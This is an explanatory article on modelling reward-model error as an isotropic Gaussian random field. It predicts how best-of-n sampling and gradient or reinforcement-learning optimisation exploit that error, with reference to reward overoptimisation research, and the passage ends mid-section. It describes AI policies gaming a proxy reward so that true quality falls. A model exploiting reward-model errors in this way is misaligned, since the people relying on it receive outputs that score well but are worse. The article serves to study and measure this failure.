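# Do isotropic random-field models describe the errors of learned reward models?

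## What does it mean to treat a reward model's error as an isotropic random field?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually a language model, by how much people would prefer them. Developers use reward models because people have to check qualities such as helpfulness or factual accuracy carefully, and training needs more judgements than they can supply. The scores contain errors, so training that pushes a system hard towards high scores also pushes it towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

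An isotropic random field mathematically describes noise that is spread over a space, varies smoothly over short distances, and has the same statistics in every direction. If a reward model's errors resembled such noise, one could calculate how much harm optimisation would do without knowing where any particular error lies.

### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Training starts from pairs. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a review of the field, point out that people often find it easier to choose between two responses than to write a good one. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring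 response a to response b depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the total log-probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices across all recorded pairs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the reward difference by a noise scale. A larger scale represents annotators whose choices depend less on quality.

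The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A reward model's error therefore has a definite size only after someone fixes a zero point and a scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model until the average reward of the starting system was zero.

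The system under optimisation is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs. The simplest way to optimise it is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's own weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It then maximises

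(average score) − λK,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute K, take the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy, and average it over outputs of the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The penalised problem has an exact solution, exponential tilting, which multiplies the starting probability of each output by the exponential of its score divided by λ and rescales the results to sum to one. Reinforcement learning only approximates this solution.

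K also measures how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of K, because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. OpenAI reports in a post that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

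The decline in true reward while the score keeps rising is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. To observe it without the expense of human annotation, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised against the smaller models. The large model's score is the gold reward, and the small model's score is the proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

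### The error as a function

Write V for the gold reward, U for the proxy reward and W for the error, U − V. Then

U = V + W

holds by definition for every proxy, however poor. The equation acquires content only through assumptions about W.

The simplest assumption is that each output has its own random error, independent of the others. Gao and colleagues discuss a toy model of this sort. Aouad and colleagues similarly treat the gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, and their theory includes no measure of how close two responses are. That can be enough for choosing among separately drawn outputs. It fails for an optimiser that improves an output in small steps by following slopes, because noise that is independent at every point has no slope.

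The researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced the question of how the two kinds of optimisation differ to writing on AI alignment in 2019, when he asked how gradient descent and other local search interact with Goodhart's law. He had often pictured optimisation as drawing samples until one scores highly, but doubted that this described most optimisation well. He proposed an experiment in which the proxy could be a true function plus a random noise function.

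A random field is a random function, used here to model the reward model's error. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, defines a random function as a collection of random variables, one for each point of a space. Geostatisticians use the term "random field" when they model, for example, how much ore lies at each location. Each draw produces a whole function. The mean function gives the average value at each point, and the covariance function C(x, y) measures how much the values at x and y tend to deviate from their averages together. In a Gaussian random field, the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal, so the mean and covariance functions determine all the statistics.

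Treating the error this way requires a space with a notion of distance, and text does not come with one. The natural candidate is the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent responses. Sun and van der Schaar note that modern reward models operate on these embeddings. Any claim about how the error varies with distance or direction may therefore hold in one representation but not another.

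A one-dimensional case is easy to picture. Let the outputs lie along a line and draw the error as a curve above and below it. Start with pure static, an unrelated random value at every point, and blur it by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The static turns into smooth hills and valleys. Benning carries out this calculation for a bell-shaped blur of width ℓ and obtains the squared-exponential covariance

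C(r) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between two points and s is the typical size of the error. The width ℓ is the correlation length, the distance over which the error stays similar. Two points one correlation length apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two correlation lengths it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes ℓ as setting the "wiggliness" of the curve.

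The same two numbers determine how often the curve reaches a given height. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives a formula for the expected number of upward crossings of a level. With the squared-exponential covariance and a mean of zero, the curve rises through zero about once every 6.3 correlation lengths, through 2s about once every 46, and through 3s about once every 570. Large errors therefore occur under this model, but they are far apart along a line.

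### Stationary and isotropic

A field is stationary if shifting the whole space leaves its statistics unchanged. Its hills and valleys then have the same typical height and width everywhere, although each particular hill has a definite location. The field is also isotropic if rotating the space leaves its statistics unchanged. On a line, a stationary Gaussian field always meets this second condition, because its covariance is the same in both directions. In two dimensions, a stationary field can fail to be isotropic. Wood grain is roughly stationary, since one part of a plank looks much like another, but it is not isotropic, because the pattern changes slowly along the grain and quickly across it.

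The literature uses "isotropic" in two ways. Benning, drawing on joint work with Leif Döring, defines a wider class, non-stationary isotropic fields, whose statistics must stay unchanged only under rotations and reflections about a fixed origin. For Gaussian fields, each kind of symmetry determines what the mean and covariance can depend on.

| Kind of field | Leaves the statistics unchanged | Mean at x | Covariance of x and y depends on |
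|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Shifts | Constant | The difference x − y |
| Non-stationary isotropic | Rotations and reflections about the origin | A function of x's distance from the origin | Both distances from the origin and the angle between x and y |
| Stationary isotropic | Shifts, rotations and reflections | Constant | Only the distance between x and y |

A linear function with random weights is isotropic in the wider sense but not stationary. Let W(x) = a · x, where the entries of a are independent normal draws with mean zero and equal variance. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the field's distribution, but the typical size of the error grows in proportion to the distance from the origin. If the origin stands for the centre of the training data, the wider class allows a reward model to become less reliable as outputs become less familiar, which the stationary isotropic class rules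 out.

Benning argues that objective functions in machine learning are typically not stationary but may still be isotropic. His argument concerns the training loss as a function of a network's weights, so it does not necessarily apply to a reward model's error as a function of outputs. It is still a reason to check for stationarity and isotropy separately.

### The assumptions

The random-field model takes the narrow class. W is a Gaussian, stationary, isotropic random field, independent of the gold reward and of the optimiser. Its constant mean can be set to zero, since a constant does not affect which output scores higher. Five assumptions remain, and each could be false while the others hold:

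1. The values of the error are Gaussian. They are therefore light-tailed: extreme errors become rare faster than exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare more slowly than that.
2. The error has the same typical size everywhere, for familiar outputs and for outputs unlike anything in the training data.
3. The error has no preferred direction. Making a response longer or more flattering is no likelier to produce a large error than any other change that covers the same distance.
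4. The error is unrelated to the gold reward.
5. The error was drawn before the optimisation and without regard to the optimiser.

Writers often run the last two together as "independent noise", but they concern different things.

Independence from the gold reward means that knowing V for every output would give no information about W. Even a very good proxy does not strictly satisfy this condition. Suppose U is the best possible prediction of V from limited information. The error is then uncorrelated with U, and since V = U − W, the covariance of W and V equals minus the variance of W. Such a proxy tends to underrate the best outputs and overrate the worst. In the Gaussian case this matters little, because multiplying U by a suitable constant makes the error at each output independent of that output's gold reward without changing the ranking. Other kinds of dependence matter more. For example,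 a reward model might reliably separate bad answers from mediocre ones but fail to separate good answers from excellent ones. Rescaling would not fix this, and the errors would be largest among the good outputs that successful optimisation reaches.

Independence from the optimiser means that the error was not shaped by, or for, the search that will run on it. The chosen output is still related to W, since any procedure that maximises U partly selects for W. Benning makes a corresponding distinction in optimisation theory, where worst-case bounds come from functions that an imagined adversary builds against the algorithm, so that every query returns a value of zero and a slope of zero. A function drawn at random is unlikely to behave that way.

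Other theoretical work makes comparable assumptions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, and Aouad and colleagues assume that whoever chose the comparison pairs knew nothing about the rewards or the upcoming prompt. But in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the training pairs came from the policy's own outputs, so what the proxy learned depended on where the search would begin.

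### Why anyone would adopt the idealisation

The most obvious reason to model the error this way is that the mathematics can be solved. If the field is Gaussian, linear algebra gives the expected error at any point from the error's known values or slopes at other points. Stationary isotropy then simplifies the covariance, which in general depends on two points in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions, to a function of the distance between them. Benning shows that under these assumptions a Bayesian descent method is ordinary gradient descent with a particular schedule of step sizes, and that in high dimensions the progress of gradient-based methods becomes almost deterministic.

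Another argument for using such a field starts from ignorance. Someone with no idea where a reward model's errors lie might want to treat all possible error functions as equally likely, but no uniform distribution over functions exists. Benning instead requires that shifting or rotating the inputs leave the distribution unchanged, and he calls the stationary isotropic Gaussian field a "zero-knowledge prior". Someone still has to choose the covariance function, including the size and correlation length of the error. One can impose isotropy on a problem by rotating its coordinates uniformly at random before the search begins. Stationarity can't be imposed in the same way because no uniform distribution over shifts exists, and Benning takes this as an early sign that stationarity may be the more troublesome assumption.

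An analyst who has not yet examined a reward model can reasonably start by assuming that its errors are evenly spread, but the analyst's ignorance is not evidence that they are. A developer who knows which outputs the annotators compared already knows something about where the model is likely to be wrong.

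## What does the random-field model predict when the best of many samples is chosen?

Best-of-n draws each of its n responses without using the scores of the others. If the responses lie many correlation lengths apart, their errors in the random-field model are practically independent normal draws, and the effect of optimisation follows from elementary statistics.

Whether responses lie that far apart depends on the representation, but it is more likely in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose each of 1,000 coordinates is an independent standard normal draw. Two random points are then about 45 units apart, and rarely more than 3 units closer or farther. Under the squared-exponential covariance, their errors have a correlation of 0.00005 if the correlation length is 10 units, but about 0.61 if it is 45 units, which is far from independent.

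Correlation of this kind makes best-of-n safer. If every pair of responses has the same error correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all the responses and an individual part. The common part moves every score equally, so only the individual part affects which response wins, and its variance is 1 − ρ times that of the whole error. More generally, *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a proof that the expected maximum of n normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln n), whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the expected maximum approaches this bound as n grows.

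The random-field model makes no assumption about the distribution of the gold reward V. To get exact numbers, we assume that V is also normal across the starting policy's responses, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_V. The error W has standard deviation σ_W. Each response then gives an independent pair (V, W), and the optimiser uses only the sum V + W.

### How much of a high score is gold reward

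The score U = V + W has variance σ_V² + σ_W². Because V and W are independent, the covariance of U with V is σ_V². Let b = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_W²). The quantity V − bU then has zero covariance with U, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. Knowing the score therefore gives no information about V − bU, whose average is zero, and so

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_W²).

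If the gold reward and the error have the same standard deviation, a high score is on average half gold reward and half error. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the gold reward, on average only a tenth of the score is gold reward.

Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and call the effect regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification of how proxies fail. In their interpretation, optimisation pressure divides between the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. They also prove that the formula holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

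As long as the error is normal and independent of V, a higher score never implies a lower expected gold reward, even if V isn't normal and E[V | U = u] is no longer a straight line. This is because the slope of E[V | U = u] equals the variance of V among responses with score u, divided by σ_W², and a variance can't be negative. The result matters because real gold rewards may well be skewed or bounded.

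### The gain from n samples

The probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by x standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). The highest of n draws tends to lie near the point where this probability is 1/n, which gives x = √(2 ln n). There appears to be no closed formula for the exact expected maximum for general n, as *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019) points out. Write m_n for this expected maximum when the draws are standard normal. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives a closer approximation:

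m_n ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n), where γ ≈ 0.577.

For n = 1,024, the first term, √(2 ln n), is 3.72 and the whole expression is 3.28. The exact value is about 3.25, so the first term alone is too high, although it describes the growth with n well.

The chosen response has an expected score of m_n √(σ_V² + σ_W²). Multiplying by b gives its expected gold reward:

E[V of the chosen response] = m_n · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_W²).

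If σ_V = σ_W = 1 and n = 1,024, the expected score is 3.25 × √2, or about 4.6, of which 2.3 is gold reward and 2.3 is error. The expected score is therefore twice the expected improvement in gold reward. Still, among responses that score 4.6, the gold reward averages 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and only about one in 1,750 has a gold reward below the starting policy's average.

If σ_W rises to 3, the expected score more than doubles, to 10.3, while the expected gold reward drops to 1.0. The noisier proxy leads to a higher score but a worse response, so one can't compare reward models by the scores that optimisation reaches.

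These figures are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold reward can fall as n grows, even in the random-field model. If σ_V = σ_W = 1 and a later sample beats a current best response with a proxy score of 4.6, the new response has a lower gold reward than the old one a little over two times in five. Gao and colleagues show a drop and recovery for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the winner was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A drop in gold reward is therefore evidence against the model only if it appears in the average over many prompts.

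### The ceiling set by the KL divergence

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy, ln n − (n − 1)/n, follows from a ranking argument. A response's rank q is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below it. Under the starting policy, q is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n uniform draws has density n·qⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes a response at rank q more probable by that factor. The logarithm of the factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln q, and the average of ln q under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives the formula. The result does not depend on the distribution of the scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formula by a similar route and shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score. The second condition is stricter than necessary. In a Gaussian field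 over a continuous space, many responses share each score, but the ranking argument still holds because the chance of drawing two responses with exactly equal scores is zero.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound for language models, because text is discrete. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For n = 1,024, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about one in 200 million. Long free-form answers can easily meet that condition, unlike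 yes-or-no answers.

The KL divergence limits how much gold reward any policy can gain, including one that sees V directly. The proof uses the entropy inequality. For any function f of the output, starting policy Q and new policy P,

E_P[f] ≤ K + ln E_Q[exp(f)].

This follows from writing the expectation on the right as an average over P of exp(f) times Q/P, the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that average is at least the average of the logarithm, which is E_P[f] − K. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) cites a stronger statement from a textbook by Robert Gray: K is the least upper bound of E_P[f] − ln E_Q[exp(f)] over all suitable functions f.

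Aouad and colleagues apply the inequality to a multiple of the reward. Set f = tV for a positive number t. For a normal V with mean zero, ln E_Q[exp(tV)] = t²σ_V²/2. Dividing by t gives

E_P[V] ≤ K/t + tσ_V²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ_V, where it equals σ_V√(2K). With 1,024 samples, K is about 5.9 nats, so the bound is 3.4 when σ_V = 1. Choosing by the gold reward would yield 3.25, and choosing by the noisy proxy yields 2.3. Mroueh proves the same bound for every reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed it.

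Exponential tilting reaches the corresponding ceiling for the proxy exactly. Write σ_U for the standard deviation of the score. Multiplying a normal density by exp(U/λ) shifts its mean by σ_U²/λ without changing its width, at a cost of σ_U²/(2λ²) nats. The average score is therefore σ_U√(2K), and by the regression formula the average gold reward is

σ_V √(2K) · σ_V/σ_U.

The last factor is the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the starting policy. The predicted gold reward increases linearly from zero with d, the square root of K. Best-of-n falls slightly below this line, gaining 2.3 at 5.9 nats, where tilting gains 2.4.

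| Samples n | K in nats | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | Ceiling on gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 2.23 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.44 |
| 1,048,576 | 12.86 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.07 |

The table uses σ_V = σ_W = 1. Increasing the number of samples by a factor of 1,024, from about a thousand to about a million, multiplies the gold reward by 1.5. The gold reward keeps rising as more samples are drawn, but the gain from each additional sample shrinks quickly.

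### Vanishing correlation and rising mean

It is easy to find a result that seems to contradict this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold u, and then raising the threshold. They prove that for jointly normal V and W the correlation between proxy and gold reward among the surviving cases goes to zero. In the independent case it shrinks in proportion to

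σ_V √(σ_V² + σ_W²) / (u σ_W).

The same work proves that the mean gold reward among the survivors keeps growing in proportion to the threshold, with the slope b from the regression formula, so a heavily optimised proxy is not useless. For σ_V = σ_W = 1, the two quantities change as follows.

| Responses kept | Correlation of proxy and gold reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
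| Score above 0 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Score above 4.6 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Score above 10 | 0.13 | 5.1 |

Among responses that pass a high threshold, the correlation between proxy and gold reward falls. Most of these responses pass only narrowly, so their proxy scores hardly vary, but their gold rewards still vary as much as before around the value that the score predicts. Similarly, entrance marks at a selective university may barely predict the grades of admitted students, even though those students do far better than the rejected applicants would have done. A developer who wants to know whether more optimisation would hurt needs the mean gold reward of the selected responses, because the correlation only measures how well the proxy ranks them.

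Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign Goodhart. They reserve "weak" for when the expected gold reward stays below some limit short of its maximum, and "strong" for when it falls to its minimum.

They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the gold reward. If V and W have covariance c, the slope becomes

(σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_W² + 2c).

Their result requires the gold reward to vary more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. The slope is also positive when the error is independent of the gold reward, because c is then zero. A negative slope requires c to be below −σ_V², which is possible only when the error varies more than the gold reward. For example, σ_V = 1, σ_W = 3 and c = −2 give a slope of −1/6. Selecting on such a proxy lowers the expected gold reward from the first step, because the two are negatively correlated. Under a jointly normal model,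 the expected gold reward can therefore rise or fall with more optimisation, but it can't rise first and then fall.

### Maximising the proxy as hard as possible

In a 2019 reply to Garrabrant's question about local search, John Maxwell argued that if a proxy is the thing one wants plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should maximise it as hard as one can. The highest score will tend to occur where both the noise and the gold reward are high. Another participant in the discussion argued similarly that, for someone with no useful knowledge of the error, the output with the highest proxy reward also has the highest expected gold reward.

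This is correct for the random-field model, apart from the resources that sampling uses. Maxwell called it an important assumption that the noise has constant variance and is unrelated to the gold reward, and he expected learned models to violate it. Their errors are probably larger on inputs unlike the training data, so the top-scoring responses might be unusual ones that scored highly mainly because of noise. By the regression formula with σ_V = 1, a score of 4.6 implies an expected gold reward of 2.3 if σ_W is 1, but only 0.18 if σ_W is 5. If the pool contains both kinds of response, those with the larger σ_W also reach extreme scores more often. The argument also requires light-tailed errors, because a heavy-tailed error can account for nearly all of an extreme score.

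Other analyses that start from normal rewards do predict a plateau or a fall, each because of an added assumption. Aouad and colleagues replace the fixed error size with a limited set of M comparisons, which involve at most 2M responses, and assume that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any prompt. The gold reward can then never exceed σ_V√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however large K becomes, because the data contain no information about the remaining responses. If 300 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, this limit is lower than the KL ceiling above about 6.4 nats. The random-field model has no such limit, since a new sample's score is as informative as any earlier one's.

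Mroueh obtains a decline in gold reward by assuming that a measure of how far the proxy overestimates the gold reward grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence, K. A penalty that grows this fast eventually outweighs a gain proportional to √K. In the random-field model the same measure grows only as √K, so the gain remains larger than the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward did eventually fall, and they infer that the noise violates the assumptions behind the regression formula or that some other kind of failure is involved.

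## What does the random-field model predict when the proxy is climbed step by step?

Each step of gradient ascent or reinforcement learning starts from the current position and moves towards higher scores nearby. Unlike best-of-n, these methods therefore use one response's score as information about its neighbours. Their results depend on the slopes of the error as well as its size, and the slopes depend on the correlation length.

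To compare slopes, we need to give the gold reward a spatial structure too, so let V now be a stationary, isotropic Gaussian random field with mean zero, independent of W. Both fields have squared-exponential covariance, with sizes σ_V and σ_W and correlation lengths ℓ_V and ℓ_W. The search moves a single output through the space, not a whole policy, so results about the slopes of U apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

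### Equal correlation lengths

If ℓ_V = ℓ_W, both fields have the same correlation ρ(x, y) between any two points x and y, so their covariances are proportional. Take b = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_W²), the gold share of a high score under sampling, and let R = V − bU. The covariance of R at x with the proxy at y is

σ_V² ρ(x, y) − b(σ_V² + σ_W²) ρ(x, y) = 0.

Under sampling, the corresponding calculation showed only that R at one response is independent of that response's own score. Here the covariance is zero for every pair of points, and all the variables are jointly normal, so the whole field R is independent of the whole field U. An optimiser that sees only U therefore chooses its final point x* without any information about R. Since R averages zero everywhere,

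E[V(x*)] = b · E[U(x*)].

The model predicts that expected gold reward is b times expected proxy reward, whatever the search method. Slopes and curvatures of the proxy are functions of U, so computing them gives an optimiser no information about R. The result covers gradient ascent, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It requires only that V and W share one correlation function, not that they be stationary or isotropic.

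Given the whole of U, the expected gold reward at any point is b times the proxy there, so Maxwell's advice to maximise the proxy as hard as possible also holds for climbing. The proxy field has the same distribution as the gold field multiplied by σ_U/σ_V, where σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_W², so its expected maximum is larger by that factor. Multiplying by b shows that the expected gold reward at the proxy's highest point is σ_V/σ_U times the expected maximum of the gold reward. This fraction is 71% if the error's standard deviation equals the gold reward's, and 32% if it is three times as large.

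As with best-of-n, these are averages, and the gold reward can still drop during a single climb.

The proof also requires that nobody used V to choose the starting point, a condition that matters in practice.

### Different correlation lengths

There is no general reason why a reward model's error should vary over the same distances as the gold reward. Suppose the lengths differ. Over a short distance ε, the squared-exponential covariance implies that a field of size σ and correlation length ℓ changes by an amount with variance

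2σ²(1 − exp(−ε²/2ℓ²)) ≈ ε² σ²/ℓ².

The slope in any direction therefore has variance g = σ²/ℓ². Halving the correlation length doubles the typical slope without changing the typical size of the field.

The slope of the proxy is the sum of two independent normal slopes, with variances g_V and g_W in each direction. By the same regression argument as for values, the expected slope of V, given the slope of U, is g_V/(g_V + g_W) times the slope of U. A small step uphill on the proxy thus yields, for each unit of proxy reward gained, an expected gold gain of

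g_V / (g_V + g_W).

Sampling yields b, which depends only on the sizes. Some examples:

| σ_V | σ_W | ℓ_V | ℓ_W | Gold share, sampling | Gold share, small uphill step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Climbing has a lower gold share than sampling exactly when the error has a shorter correlation length than the gold reward, regardless of their sizes. In the second row, the error is no larger than the gold reward but three times as steep, so it determines most of the step's direction. In the last row, the error is large but changes slowly, so climbing has a higher gold share than sampling.

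In his reply to Garrabrant, Maxwell described the unfavourable case, where the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases that gradient methods tend to find but random samples rarely land on. He also noted that the slope of the proxy still correlates with the slope of the gold reward. This is consistent with the formula, in which the gold share of a small step is never negative.

### A start that is already good

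The formula for a small step leaves out what happens to the value at the start. Benning derives a prediction for longer steps while studying a different problem, gradient descent on a training loss that the optimiser sees through independent noise. Applied to reward models, with the error in place of the noise, it gives the expected gold reward after one straight step of length r uphill, from a point with proxy reward u and slope G:

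exp(−r²/2ℓ_V²) · (b·u + r·G·g_V/(g_V + g_W)).

The second term in the brackets is the gain from climbing. The exponential factor is the correlation between values of V a distance r apart, and it shrinks the starting value as well as the gain.

This matters if the search starts from a response already chosen for its quality. Developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a language model trained on good examples, so its outputs are better than a random point in the space of possible outputs. Suppose the starting response has a gold reward of 2 and no error. Then 2 replaces b·u in the formula. Let the outputs lie along a line, with σ_V = 1, σ_W = 3 and both correlation lengths equal to 3. The typical slope of the proxy is 1.05, and a tenth of that slope comes from the gold reward.

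The expected gold reward starts at 2, rises to 2.02 after half a unit and then falls. The proxy keeps rising until 2.2 units, where it reaches 3.3 and the expected gold reward has fallen to 1.7. The random-field model can therefore produce the overoptimisation pattern, a small rise followed by a larger fall, even with equal correlation lengths. The straight-line result doesn't apply here because the starting point was chosen using information about V.

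The fall matters less in more dimensions. An isotropic field has an independent slope of the same typical size along each coordinate, so the total slope grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions it is about 10.5. In the same calculation, the gold reward then rises from 2 to 3.3 and is still 3.2 where the proxy peaks. The gold reward falls below its starting value only if the start's advantage is large compared with what the gold part of the slope can add within a few units.

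### Climbed and sampled points with the same score

Garrabrant's proposed experiment tests whether a point's value on the true function depends on how an optimiser found it, and not only on its proxy score. The experimenter draws one group of points at random. A second group also starts at random, but local search then raises each point's proxy score. The experimenter keeps only the points from both groups that fall in the same narrow band of proxy scores, and compares their true values. If the second group's true values are lower, local search gives worse results than random sampling even at an equal proxy score.

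Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen carried this out with small neural networks. Their true function was a network with three hidden layers of ten units each. They trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were too smooth and too easy to copy. The proxy was a network of the same shape, fitted to the true function's values at 50 random points. They drew a million points, moved each by 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared climbed with unclimbed points whose proxy values were within 0.01 of a given value. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

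At equal proxy value, the climbed points fairly consistently had lower true values. The two then trained the proxy to match the true function's gradients instead of its values, and the climbed points had higher true values. As a check, they chose the best of 100 random points instead of taking gradient steps. This made no difference at equal proxy value, as one would expect.

In the random-field model, a point reached by climbing can have a lower or higher expected gold reward than a sampled point with the same proxy score. With σ_V = σ_W = 1, a sampled point with a proxy value of 1 has an expected gold reward of 0.5. A point reached by a short climb from an average point to that proxy value has an expected gold reward of about 0.1 if the error has a shorter correlation length than the gold reward, as in the second row of the table, and about 0.9 if the lengths are swapped.

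A difference remains near the top of a climb. On a line with ℓ_V = 3 and ℓ_W = 1, regressing V on both the height and the curvature of the proxy gives

expected gold reward = 0.60 × height − 0.18 × curvature,

where a positive curvature means that the proxy bends downwards on both sides. Among all points with a proxy value of 2, the average curvature is 1.1 and the average gold reward is 1.0. Among those with a curvature of 3, the average gold reward is only 0.65. Gradient ascent ends at peaks, where the proxy bends downwards more sharply than at a typical point of the same height, and a sharp peak is likelier to come from the rough field than from the smooth one. If the error is instead the smoother field, the sign of the curvature term reverses, and the points with a curvature of 3 average 1.35.

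This fits the change in training. Fitting 50 values does little to control the proxy's slopes between those points. Fitting gradients reduces g_W directly, but small slope errors can add up over long distances, so the error in the values may remain large. Climbing has the higher gold share when the error is large but its slopes are gentle.

But the match is only qualitative. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen did not report the sizes or slopes of their errors, and they fitted their proxy to the true function, so its error was not independent of that function. For example, a network fitted to too few points may miss fine detail in V, and the error then contains that detail with its sign reversed. The first result does show that their value-fitted proxy U(x) was not the exact expected value of V(x) given the 50 data points. If it had been, any point chosen using U would have had an expected true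 value equal to its proxy value, so climbed and sampled points would have done equally well. To test the random-field explanation directly, one could measure the variances of V, W and their slopes at random points, calculate the two gold shares, and check whether the difference between them predicts the result for each pair of functions.

Offline optimisation offers related evidence, because it fits a surrogate function to a fixed set of past measurements and then optimises that surrogate, much as one optimises a reward model. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) builds on a method by Hoang and colleagues that fits the surrogate to the true function's gradients, estimated from pairs of measurements. The new method first trains on simulated functions derived from Gaussian random fields, then fine-tunes on the small real dataset.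 *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the surrogate less sharp often improved the outcome, by up to 9.6%. Both methods reflect the idea that gradient search depends on the quality of the surrogate's slopes. The sharpness result is weaker evidence for the formula, because flattening a surrogate can remove true slopes along with false ones.

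### Equal scores and equal effort

Climbing can still be the better method despite giving a lower true value at an equal score, because it usually reaches higher scores. Maxwell expected the climbed points to have higher true values if one compared the best few points of each group instead of points in the same score band.

In many dimensions, the random-field model predicts that climbing the proxy can raise the gold reward more than sampling does. Take the unfavourable second row of the table in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where the typical slope of the proxy is 33. A single step of one unit from an average point raises the expected proxy reward by 21, most of which is error, and the expected gold reward by 3.2. The best of 1,024 independent samples has an expected gold reward of only 2.3. *Gradient descent in Gaussian random fields as a toy model* (2018) similarly finds that, for a loss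 function with squared-exponential covariance, random search does better in few dimensions and gradient descent does better in many.

This example is suspect because a proxy reward of 21 is 15 standard deviations above the mean. The reward gets that high because isotropy gives the field 1,000 independent slopes and lets the search follow them all at once. A real reward model may be steep in only a few directions, and a text optimiser cannot move freely in every direction of an embedding space.

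### Nearly identical curves from different runs

In high dimensions, random errors produce smooth and repeatable optimisation curves. Benning and Döring (2024), in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension*, study methods that choose each new point by combining the starting point with the gradients seen so far. These include gradient descent, the usual forms of momentum and the conjugate gradient method, whether they minimise or maximise.

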